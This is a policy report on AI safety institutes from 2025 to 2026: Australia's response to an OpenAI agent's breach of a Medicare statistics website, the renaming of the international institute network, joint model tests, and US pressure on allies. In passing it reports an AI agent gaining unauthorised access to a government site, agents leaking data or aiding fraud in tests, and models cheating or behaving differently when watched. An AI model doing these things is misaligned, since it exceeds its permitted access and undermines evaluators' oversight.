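On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor, and the information has since become public. But the delay showed the weakness of relying on companies to report their own accidents. The head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the cyberintelligence agency, told the October inquiry that the directorate was learning about AI agents' escapes largely from the media and voluntary conversations.

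The government had begun to change course before it knew about the breach. In July it promised national standards for AI (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, *AI in Australia's interests*) and set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The office has to design the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia" (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Office of AI*). Attracting AI companies is therefore the Office of AI's job, and the safety institute did not get the commercial tasks of its American counterpart.

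On 10 November the government went further and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although the EU AI Office had been enforcing similar duties since August.

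The institute would stay separate from the regulator, but the plan would give its tests much more force. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments. The law firm Piper Alderman describes its role more loosely as providing technical expertise and oversight, so it is unclear whether the institute would run every test itself or check the work of others. The government has not said which models the rules would cover. It plans to introduce the law in 2027.

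If parliament passes the plan, the institute will have moved in less than two years from advising other agencies to examining companies under a law with penalties for those that refuse. This would add to its founding task of testing AI, not replace it. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the plan provided for the staff to do this work. The question is fair because the institute's original budget has to pay for all four teams, and assessing each new frontier model could easily take most of the evaluators' time.

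## The renaming of the international network and what names show

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Five of its ten member bodies had "safety" in their names at the time. Australia, which has one of the five, had announced its AI Safety Institute only two weeks earlier.

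### From San Francisco to San Diego

The United States co-founded the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and became its first chair. It also hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. Members confirmed the new name there and the United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The announcement is dated 9 December, a day after *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change from a draft document. The Network published a list of agreed practices under its new name in February 2026, which some accounts mistakenly give as the date of the renaming.

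The head of Korea AISI said the name change was meant to realign the Network's priorities with rapid changes in AI, according to *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025). He also confirmed a report that the change followed calls, led by the United Kingdom, to move away from the old name. His explanation is incomplete, because rapid progress in AI could equally be a reason to emphasize safety more.

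### The mission statement and the announcement

The table compares the wording of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) with that of the 2025 announcement, which is slightly shorter. The counts include headlines and plurals.

| Word | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 16 | 2 |
| Security | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 9 |
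| Innovation | 2 | 1 |
| Risk | 7 | 0 |

Some of these counts are higher because they include the Network's own names. Excluding those names, "safety" falls from 13 uses in the earlier text to none in the 2025 text, while "evaluation" rises from two to six. The 2025 text uses "security" only in the name of the British institute, so the Network did not simply replace "safety" with "security" as Britain had done.

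The tasks changed too, though less than the vocabulary.

| Task in 2024 | In the 2025 announcement |
|---|---|
| Develop common ways of testing advanced AI | Kept, and now the main task |
| Research the risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Kept for capabilities; no mention of risks |
| Share approaches to interpreting test results | Only a general aim of agreeing on best practices |
| Suggest solutions that reduce harm | Missing |
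| Involve countries at all levels of development | Missing |
| No comparable task | Added: the United Kingdom coordinates the Network |

The announcement also presents public trust as a way to increase AI adoption and create jobs. But it is a British press release, while all ten members agreed on the mission statement. The members do not seem to have issued a new joint statement, so the tasks missing from the announcement may still be part of the Network's purpose.

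A fact sheet that NIST published for the Network's launch is closer in kind to the British press release. It repeatedly mentions innovation and warns that a patchwork of rules could hamper it, so economic language was not new in 2025. But it also announced work on particular harms, with governments and charities promising more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made sexual images and voices used for fraud. The members had also agreed on six principles for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

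### The Network's work before and after

Even before the renaming, the Network's joint tests were mostly about how to measure AI systems. In November 2024, testers ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts not in a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. The next exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department put the Network's new name on that page in June 2026, so readers could easily think the Network already had that name when it ran the test.

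The July 2025 exercise was closer to the dangers that safety institutes were founded to study. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages that tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents passed about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise on conversations. The two exercises used different models and data, so the comparison is rough.

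The testers also used AI models to grade the agents, and the models' grades differed from those of human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases. In a separate part of the exercise, on cyberattacks, the testers found that software faults in the test environment had affected 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed. A tester who missed these faults could have underestimated the agents' capabilities.

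These findings matter for safety, but the participants said their main aim was to understand the methods, not to examine the models' results. They also kept the models anonymous, so outsiders could not tell which products had failed.

In 2026 the Network focused even more on methods. In February it published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should define their aims in advance, let others repeat their tests and report how uncertain the results are. The six principles of 2024 also included transparency and reproducibility, but they were for assessing risks, while the new list is about evaluations in general.

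One open question was whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. If an AI model answers difficult chemistry questions well, evaluators using a risk model would consider whether its answers help someone who also needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. Without a risk model, they can learn little about the danger from the test score. It is surprising that a group founded to study AI risks left this question open, although some useful evaluations do measure only general ability.

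The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July and completed its first detailed guide, *Best Practice* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use four to explore how the model behaves, 72 to improve the instructions it receives, and 24 for the final score. Using the same questions to improve the instructions and to calculate the score could make the score too high.

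The guide also deals with problems from the earlier exercises. It tells evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgements and to read records of failed tests. It warns that models may cheat, or behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

But the guide leaves out most of the tests that would be useful for judging severe risks:

- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards;
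- tests of AI agents;
- "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user;
- "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something, such as plan a cyberattack.

It also excludes the interpretation of results, one of the four priorities in the 2024 mission statement. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run these first. The members may cover the other kinds of tests later. They plan to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

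Three members published papers on the open questions at about the same time. The Canadian institute argued for openness about methods, except where details could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision their results would inform. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covered testing whole products.

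Research on particular harms is harder to find after the renaming. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported that, as late as July 2025, Australia and Canada led a Network research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content. UK AISI's two accounts of the Network's work in 2026 mention neither a successor to that agenda nor a fourth joint test.

### The members' own names

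| Member | Name in November 2024 | Name in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute; the industry department took part | Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Same |
| European Union | European AI Office | Same |
| France | No institute yet | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Same |
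| Kenya | Network documents name only the country | Network documents name only the country |
| Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Same |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Same |
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), renamed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026 |

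Only Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the name of an existing body. Six Network members had the word in their names in 2024 and five did in late 2026, so the Network's new name did not reflect a general move by members to drop the word.

An American example shows how little a name can reveal. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a continuing move away from safety. But the new consortium has a group on chemical and biological security and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools. Because NIST had never published records of the old consortium's meetings or achievements, outsiders cannot check whether its work changed too.

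### A signal to politicians at home

Governments may have renamed the Network to impress their own politicians. If so, we would expect each government to describe the Network in terms that suited its domestic policy, while the shared work stayed much the same.

The British and American governments described the Network differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that US CAISI takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". UK AISI's article on the same list of practices mentions none of these aims. NIST also credits US CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute and had a different mission.

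Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) called the upcoming Seoul gathering a meeting of "AI Security Institutes", although most members do not use that name.

This explanation fits the other members poorly. Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes, where voters and politicians were most likely to notice it, so they had little to gain at home from removing it from the name of an international group that few people had heard of.

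### A compromise to keep the United States involved

The members may also have chosen a neutral name because the American government disliked the old one. The best evidence for this would be a record of an American objection. Weaker evidence would be that the United States participated less under the old name and more after the change.

The American record partly fits. The United States helped lead the joint test of November 2024 but is missing from the lists of participants in both 2025 exercises. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* gives a total of ten countries without naming them, so the United States could be among them. US CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network's 2026 guide builds heavily on a NIST draft. A standards agency like NIST would also naturally use the word "measurement".

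The network's new name uses neither "safety" nor "security", and it looks like one that all ten governments could accept. The British government might have preferred "security" if it had chosen the name alone. In October 2026 it renewed a 2024 partnership with Canada on the "Science of AI Safety" as a partnership on "AI security", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

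But the old name did not stop the United States from attending the Network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, a month after it removed "safety" from its own institute's name. Its absence from the earlier tests could also have had other causes, such as the change of president in January 2025. No member seems to have said publicly that the United States asked for a new name.

If the members did make this compromise, its benefits were limited. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Britain coordinated the Network at the time, but the Network has no power to give its members access to models.

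### An accurate name for narrower work

The new name may simply describe what the Network does. Werner (2025), in *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science*, interpreted it as a sign of a growing focus on scientific measurement. If this explanation is right, we would expect the Network to publish mainly on evaluation methods and do less on other subjects, as it did in 2026. The members also wrote in their joint guide that the Network had "re-focused its work on strengthening the science that underpins AI evaluations".

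This is the best-supported of the three explanations, but it does not mean that the renaming caused the change. The joint tests had been mainly about methods from the start, so the new name partly described work the network was already doing. The wish to keep the United States involved could still explain when the members changed the name and why they avoided "security".

Narrower work can still serve safety, just as a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water protects people's health even if its name mentions only chemistry. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris declaration of November 2026 recognised the Network's role in making evaluations comparable, as part of a commitment that covers misuse and loss of control.

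The Network's mission has nevertheless partly narrowed, because its recent publications do little to suggest ways of reducing harm or to interpret what test results mean for the public. The planned work on agents could reverse some of this if it covers agents that deceive their operators or break out of a test. Guidance limited to how well agents complete office tasks would suit the new name just as well but contribute much less to the purpose the members agreed on in San Francisco.

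## United States pressure on allied governments

In 2025 and 2026 the US government tried to influence its allies' AI policies through speeches, diplomatic letters, tariff threats, and agreements on trade and technology. In 2026 it also restricted foreign access to new American models. Most of this pressure concerned laws that bind American companies. The US government asked much less of its allies' safety bodies, and most of the changes at those bodies had earlier, domestic causes.

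### Speeches, letters and tariff threats

Vice President JD Vance made the public argument at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said near the start, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Vance also complained that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws on US tech companies", which he said America "cannot and will not accept", according to Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025). His main example was the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle content, so part of his complaint had little to do with AI. He threatened no specific penalty, but President Trump had announced 25 per cent tariffs on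 steel and aluminium the day before, so Vance's audience knew the administration might impose penalties.

The US government made a more specific objection in April 2025, the closest any American objection came to the work of a safety body. Its mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission and several European governments about the draft GPAI Code of Practice, which the AI Office was in charge of preparing. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reports that the letter opposed adopting the code in its current form, and Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reports that the letter called the code "excessively burdensome".

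On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules that he thought discriminated against American companies. He also threatened to restrict exports of advanced American technology, such as chips. His warning to "all Countries with Digital Taxes, Legislation, Rules, or Regulations", quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes*, was broad enough to cover the AI Act, but he did not mention the Act. DW's *Digital taxes put US-EU trade talks under pressure* identified his main European targets as the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the market power of the largest platforms. The EU and the United States had already agreed a trade truce, but it had not settled their dispute over digital rules.

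### What the agreements say about AI

In their trade deal, Korea and the United States commit to ensure that US companies "do not face unnecessary barriers" in laws on digital services, according to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) with President Lee Jae Myung, published that November. These laws include rules on network usage fees (which internet providers charge companies that send a lot of traffic) and online platforms.

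The fact sheet does not mention the AI Basic Act or AI model testing. It covers details as small as which names American cheeses may use in Korea, so the negotiators could easily have added a line on AI law if it had been a priority. The general promise could still apply to AI services in a later dispute.

The US government addressed the safety bodies in separate Technology Prosperity Deals. It signed one with the United Kingdom on 18 September 2025 and others with Japan and Korea during Trump's visit to Asia in late October. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that with the British deal the United States was "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide" and exporting its technology (White House, *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, 2025).

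Each Technology Prosperity Deal has a clause on the country's institute and US CAISI. The table quotes the British clause from the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, published by the White House, and the Japanese clause from the *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), published in "The World and Japan" Database. The Korean wording comes from a White House summary, *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). Metrology is the science of measurement.

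| Country | Purpose of the partnership with US CAISI | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" | Metrology and standards for AI models; understanding the most advanced models; exchanging staff |
| Japan | "refocusing the partnership" towards "a shared mission to promote AI innovation" | Metrology and industry standards; understanding advanced models and particular applications "to drive continued AI adoption" |
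| Korea | "refocusing the partnership" | "metrology and standards innovation" |

Only the Japanese and Korean texts contain a clause on refocusing. The British institute had already changed its name, which may be why the US government did not ask Britain for the same thing. Both clauses refocus the partnership with the American centre, and the two institutes could still test whatever they liked on their own. The White House summary of the Japanese deal mentions only metrology and standards, but the signed text also keeps the study of advanced models.

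The British and Japanese memorandums create no legal obligations and commit no money, and either side can withdraw. A former official of the White House science office and the State Department told the American Institute of Physics that the Asian deals had much in common with non-binding documents from earlier administrations.

Unusually, the British memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal between the two countries. A tariff dispute could therefore delay formal cooperation between the two institutes, even if their staff had no disagreement.

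The US and Korean governments agreed in February 2026 to set up a working group to carry out their deal (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). In June, Korea's standards agency also signed an agreement on early work toward international AI standards, described in *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations, Including UK and Australia* (Hong, 2026), with its counterparts in Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, but not the United States.

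### Access to American models

The institutes that test frontier models depend on a few American companies, and in 2026 the US government began to control whom those companies could share models with. At one point it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

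On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the British institute access to it. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, so the institutes in Japan, Korea and Australia did not have it either.

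Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let American officials test new models before the British institute did, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

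The British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is compatible with the official's account and would fit a policy of letting the Americans go first. It is less clear that the White House's request explains the case of Mythos 5.1, because none of the reports gives the date of the request.

The US government changed its position within weeks. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said his government had worked with the Americans "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. His wording suggests that Britain never lost access, but the institute had already missed Mythos 5.1. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* and Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* describe a reversal of American policy. The reversal followed lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph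 report summarised in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan also said the institute had received Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model that was not yet public.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Losing access would make it harder for Britain to find weaknesses in public systems before an attacker with the same model did. In two government pilots, officials had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in those systems.

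The US government does not seem to have asked for anything in return for restoring access, such as a weaker British law or a different list of tests. The episode is therefore good evidence that the US government could put pressure on a safety body, but weak evidence that it did so to change the body's mission. The dependence could still affect an institute's behaviour, because a director who knows that a call from the White House can end the supply of models may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the US government.

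Some institutes tried to secure access to models through their own agreements with companies. In June 2026 Korea AISI agreed to work with OpenAI on an AI evaluation framework that would reflect the Korean language and society, according to The Korea Times' *Korea becomes 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). It also agreed to cooperate with Anthropic on safety evaluations of models and agents, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry, Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*. Such agreements help when a company is willing to share a model, but they cannot override an American export restriction.

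Unlike the other bodies, the EU AI Office can demand access to models by law. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model that the Office wanted to test, the developer would face conflicting orders from the US and the EU. This has not happened, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

### The American case and the allies' replies

The US government's main argument is that foreign rules make American companies spend money on compliance and keep useful products from people. Vance said that some companies had found it easiest "to simply block EU users". In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, praised him for rejecting precautionary rules and argued that companies should be able to innovate without first asking permission. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move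 away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Chamber represents companies that would pay for compliance, so it has a financial interest in avoiding such rules.

Korea's law gives an example of such costs. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, advises them to prepare notices in Korean, label AI-generated content and document how they manage risks. A foreign company without an office in Korea may also have to appoint a representative there. One threshold for this duty is 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in annual revenue from AI services, low enough to include some fairly small companies. A developer facing different rules in each of 20 countries could reasonably decide to stay out of some of them.

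Trump's claim of discrimination is weaker, at least for AI law. He argued that digital rules gave Chinese technology companies "a complete pass", but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to any company that sells them in the EU, wherever it is based. France's Mistral AI also wanted those duties paused. American companies will bear much of the cost because they make most of the leading models.

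The allies mostly replied that rules help people trust AI and therefore use it. "We need these rules for artificial intelligence to progress," President Macron said when he closed the Paris summit. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, the allies could also point out that an accident at an American company could damage a foreign government's website. "These risks do not stop at national borders," the British government said when it learned of the White House request.

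Not all American companies share the White House's view either. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for stronger safety rules in October 2026, telling the BBC that milk and washing machines were more heavily regulated than AI.

### Did the pressure change anything?

American pressure is a convincing explanation for a decision if the pressure came first, the decision matches what the US government wanted, and no domestic factor had already made the decision likely. The table applies this test to seven decisions.

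| Decision | American act before it | Earlier cause at home | American influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK renames its institute, February 2025 | Vance's speech three days earlier | The institute already worked mainly on security risks | Possible on the wording |
| EU proposes to delay its high-risk rules, November 2025 | Letter of April and tariff threat of August 2025 | Draghi report, late standards and European companies' lobbying | Possible, as one of several causes |
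| EU AI Office starts enforcing the GPAI rules, August 2026 | The same letter and threat | The AI Act of 2024 set the powers and the date | None visible |
| Japan plans a larger institute with economic aims, December 2025 to April 2026 | Technology deal of October 2025 | The ruling party wanted an AI-friendly country in 2024 | Possible on standards |
| Korea suspends fines under the AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Trade and technology deals of autumn 2025 | Start-ups were not ready to comply | Not shown |
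| Canada puts less emphasis on AI regulation, June 2025 | General trade pressure | The AI bill had lapsed in January 2025 | Not shown |
| France's INESIA adopts its roadmap, February 2026 | Vance's speech | The government had set INESIA's tasks before the speech | None visible |

In **Britain**, the government had probably decided on most of the changes before Vance spoke, because three days would have been very little time to plan a new name and a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It could still have chosen some of the wording, such as the reference to freedom of speech, to please the new US administration. But it was not following the American example when it dropped the word "safety", because it did so before the United States.

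The **EU** is the best test because the US government told it most clearly what it wanted. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act feared the Commission would weaken its rules under pressure from Trump and American companies. The final code, due on 2 May, came out about ten weeks late. The American letter may have contributed to the delay, but publishers and other rights holders were also attacking the draft, for different reasons.

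Even so, the EU kept both the code and the starting date for the GPAI duties. In May 2025, an EU official told Euronews that the change of administration had not made American companies less cooperative. The official had a reason to sound confident, but most of the big American developers later signed the code, which supports the claim.

The EU did postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but the letter about the code did not concern those rules. If American pressure had been the main cause of the Digital Omnibus, we would expect the developers of frontier models to have received relief first. The Omnibus did remove one power connected with the code, but the developers' duties stayed the same.

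US influence is more plausible in Japan's case. In October 2025 the Japanese government agreed to a "shared mission to promote AI innovation" for J-AISI and US CAISI, and six months later the Cabinet Office's draft plan gave J-AISI a similar mission. But the government had linked AI safety with business since 2024. It also later planned, without any request from the White House, tests for weapons risks and penalties that would fall mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic.

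In **Korea**, the institute's economic language cannot have come from Trump. Its first director was already talking about companies' competitiveness at the opening ceremony, according to The Korea Times, and both the ceremony and the passage of the AI Basic Act came before Trump took office. The American trade agency's fairly mild guide to the Act calls the law "flexible", contrasts it with the EU's stricter approach and tells companies how to comply. Korea AISI also made agreements on safety evaluations with OpenAI and Anthropic despite its refocused partnership with US CAISI.

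Canada, France and Australia offer even less evidence that American pressure explains the changes. Australia chose the name "AI Safety Institute" nine months after Vance's speech and planned a regulator for frontier developers a year later.

American influence on the safety bodies is clearest in their joint work, though it probably changed how the members described that work more than the work itself. The technology deals of September and October 2025 emphasised metrology and standards, and the international network's new name, adopted that December, uses very similar vocabulary. But the United Kingdom reportedly led the calls for a new name, and the joint tests had been mainly about methods since before Trump took office.

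The United States pressed allied governments much harder over their laws than over their safety bodies, though the effect of this pressure is also uncertain. The pressure came with the threat of tariffs, and governments already looking for reasons to regulate less could cite it. The United States had less reason to target safety bodies, because most of them cannot impose any burden on an American company.

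### A change in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the US government itself was accepting some outside checks on AI. On 25 September it announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported. Four days later Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press.

The accord makes it harder for American officials to argue that any outside examination of a model is an unfair burden. But it is not legally enforceable, so they can still object when an ally requires one. Trump also continued to reject international rules, and in September he called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

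Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to surveys. The Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, reported that the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weaker Trump would make one easier to reach. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expected it to take time. The Commission is also raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN.

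A new Congress could increase US CAISI's funding or pass a law on testing, which would bring American policy closer to that of its allies. It would have less control over US pressure on allied governments, because the letter to the Commission, the tariff threat and the request to withhold models all came from the executive branch, which Trump will lead until January 2029.
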